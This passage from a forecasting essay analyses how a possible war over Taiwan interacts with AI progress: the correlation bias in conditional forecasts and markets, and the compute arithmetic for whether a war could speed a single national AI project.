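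If the shock is unrelated to AI, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 42.5%, as before. If AI progress provokes the shock, the chance falls to just under 40%, because shocks then occur mostly in worlds where AI would have reached the milestone early. The weighted formula still works if its inputs reflect this link. The chance of reaching the milestone in worlds without a shock drops from 50% to 44%, because more of them are now worlds with slow AI progress, and the chance in worlds with a shock rises from 20% to 27%.

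This also makes conditional forecasts easy to misread. In this example, 44% and 27% differ by 17 points, but a shock lowers the chance by an average of 30 points. A forecaster who compared worlds with and without a war would underestimate the war's effect, because the wars happened in the worlds where AI was advancing fastest. The same problem would affect conditional markets such as Manifold's.

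It is hard to judge how strongly the risk of war over Taiwan is linked to AI progress today. Taiwan mattered to Beijing long before AI did, and when Lin and colleagues examined the risk of war, they asked about American commitment to Taiwan and the military purges, not about AI. For the next year or two, it seems reasonable to treat the chances of war and of fast AI progress as mostly independent. That assumption becomes weaker as governments pay more attention to AI, and is weakest in scenarios where AI is close to transforming military power. A forecaster can allow for this by using separate hazard rates for fast and slow AI progress instead of one average.

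### Whether a war could speed AI up

A war might also lead governments to fund a crash AI programme, give it priority for electricity and chips, and drop rules that slow development. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers whether leaders would start to take advanced AI seriously during a conflict and launch secret projects with little room for safety research. It also notes that sabotage by both sides could delay advanced AI significantly.

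The 18% on Manifold suggests that the market's few traders expected chip losses to outweigh the gains from military research. One commenter argues that a war would probably be too short for the extra research to make up for the damage to chip supply, and that the expectation of an invasion is already encouraging work on drones. Better drones don't necessarily bring general AI closer, though, because much of the work goes into cheap hardware and small models.

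More spending couldn't quickly replace the lost chips, but a government could gather the existing ones into a single project. In the earlier example, losing 90% of new chips leaves the world with 115 units of compute after a year instead of 250. To have as much compute as it would have had without the war, a project would need about 2.2 times its planned share of the world's total. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's running AI compute in December 2025, so it would have needed about 24%. The five largest developers together used 38%, so a government that merged several of them could reach that level.

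A year later, with 145 units instead of 625, the same project would need about 47% of the world's compute to stay on plan. That would be very hard to assemble, since much of it belongs to other countries or is used for work that companies would be reluctant to give up. A war could therefore speed up the leading project for a year or so while slowing AI development elsewhere. The speedup could last longer if AI systems were already able to improve algorithms without many more chips.

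The case for a speed-up is stronger if war threatens but doesn't come, because governments would have a reason to raise spending and relax rules while Taiwan's fabs kept producing. A forecaster who includes only the damage from a war would miss this effect, which could bring forecast dates forward in scenarios without a shock.
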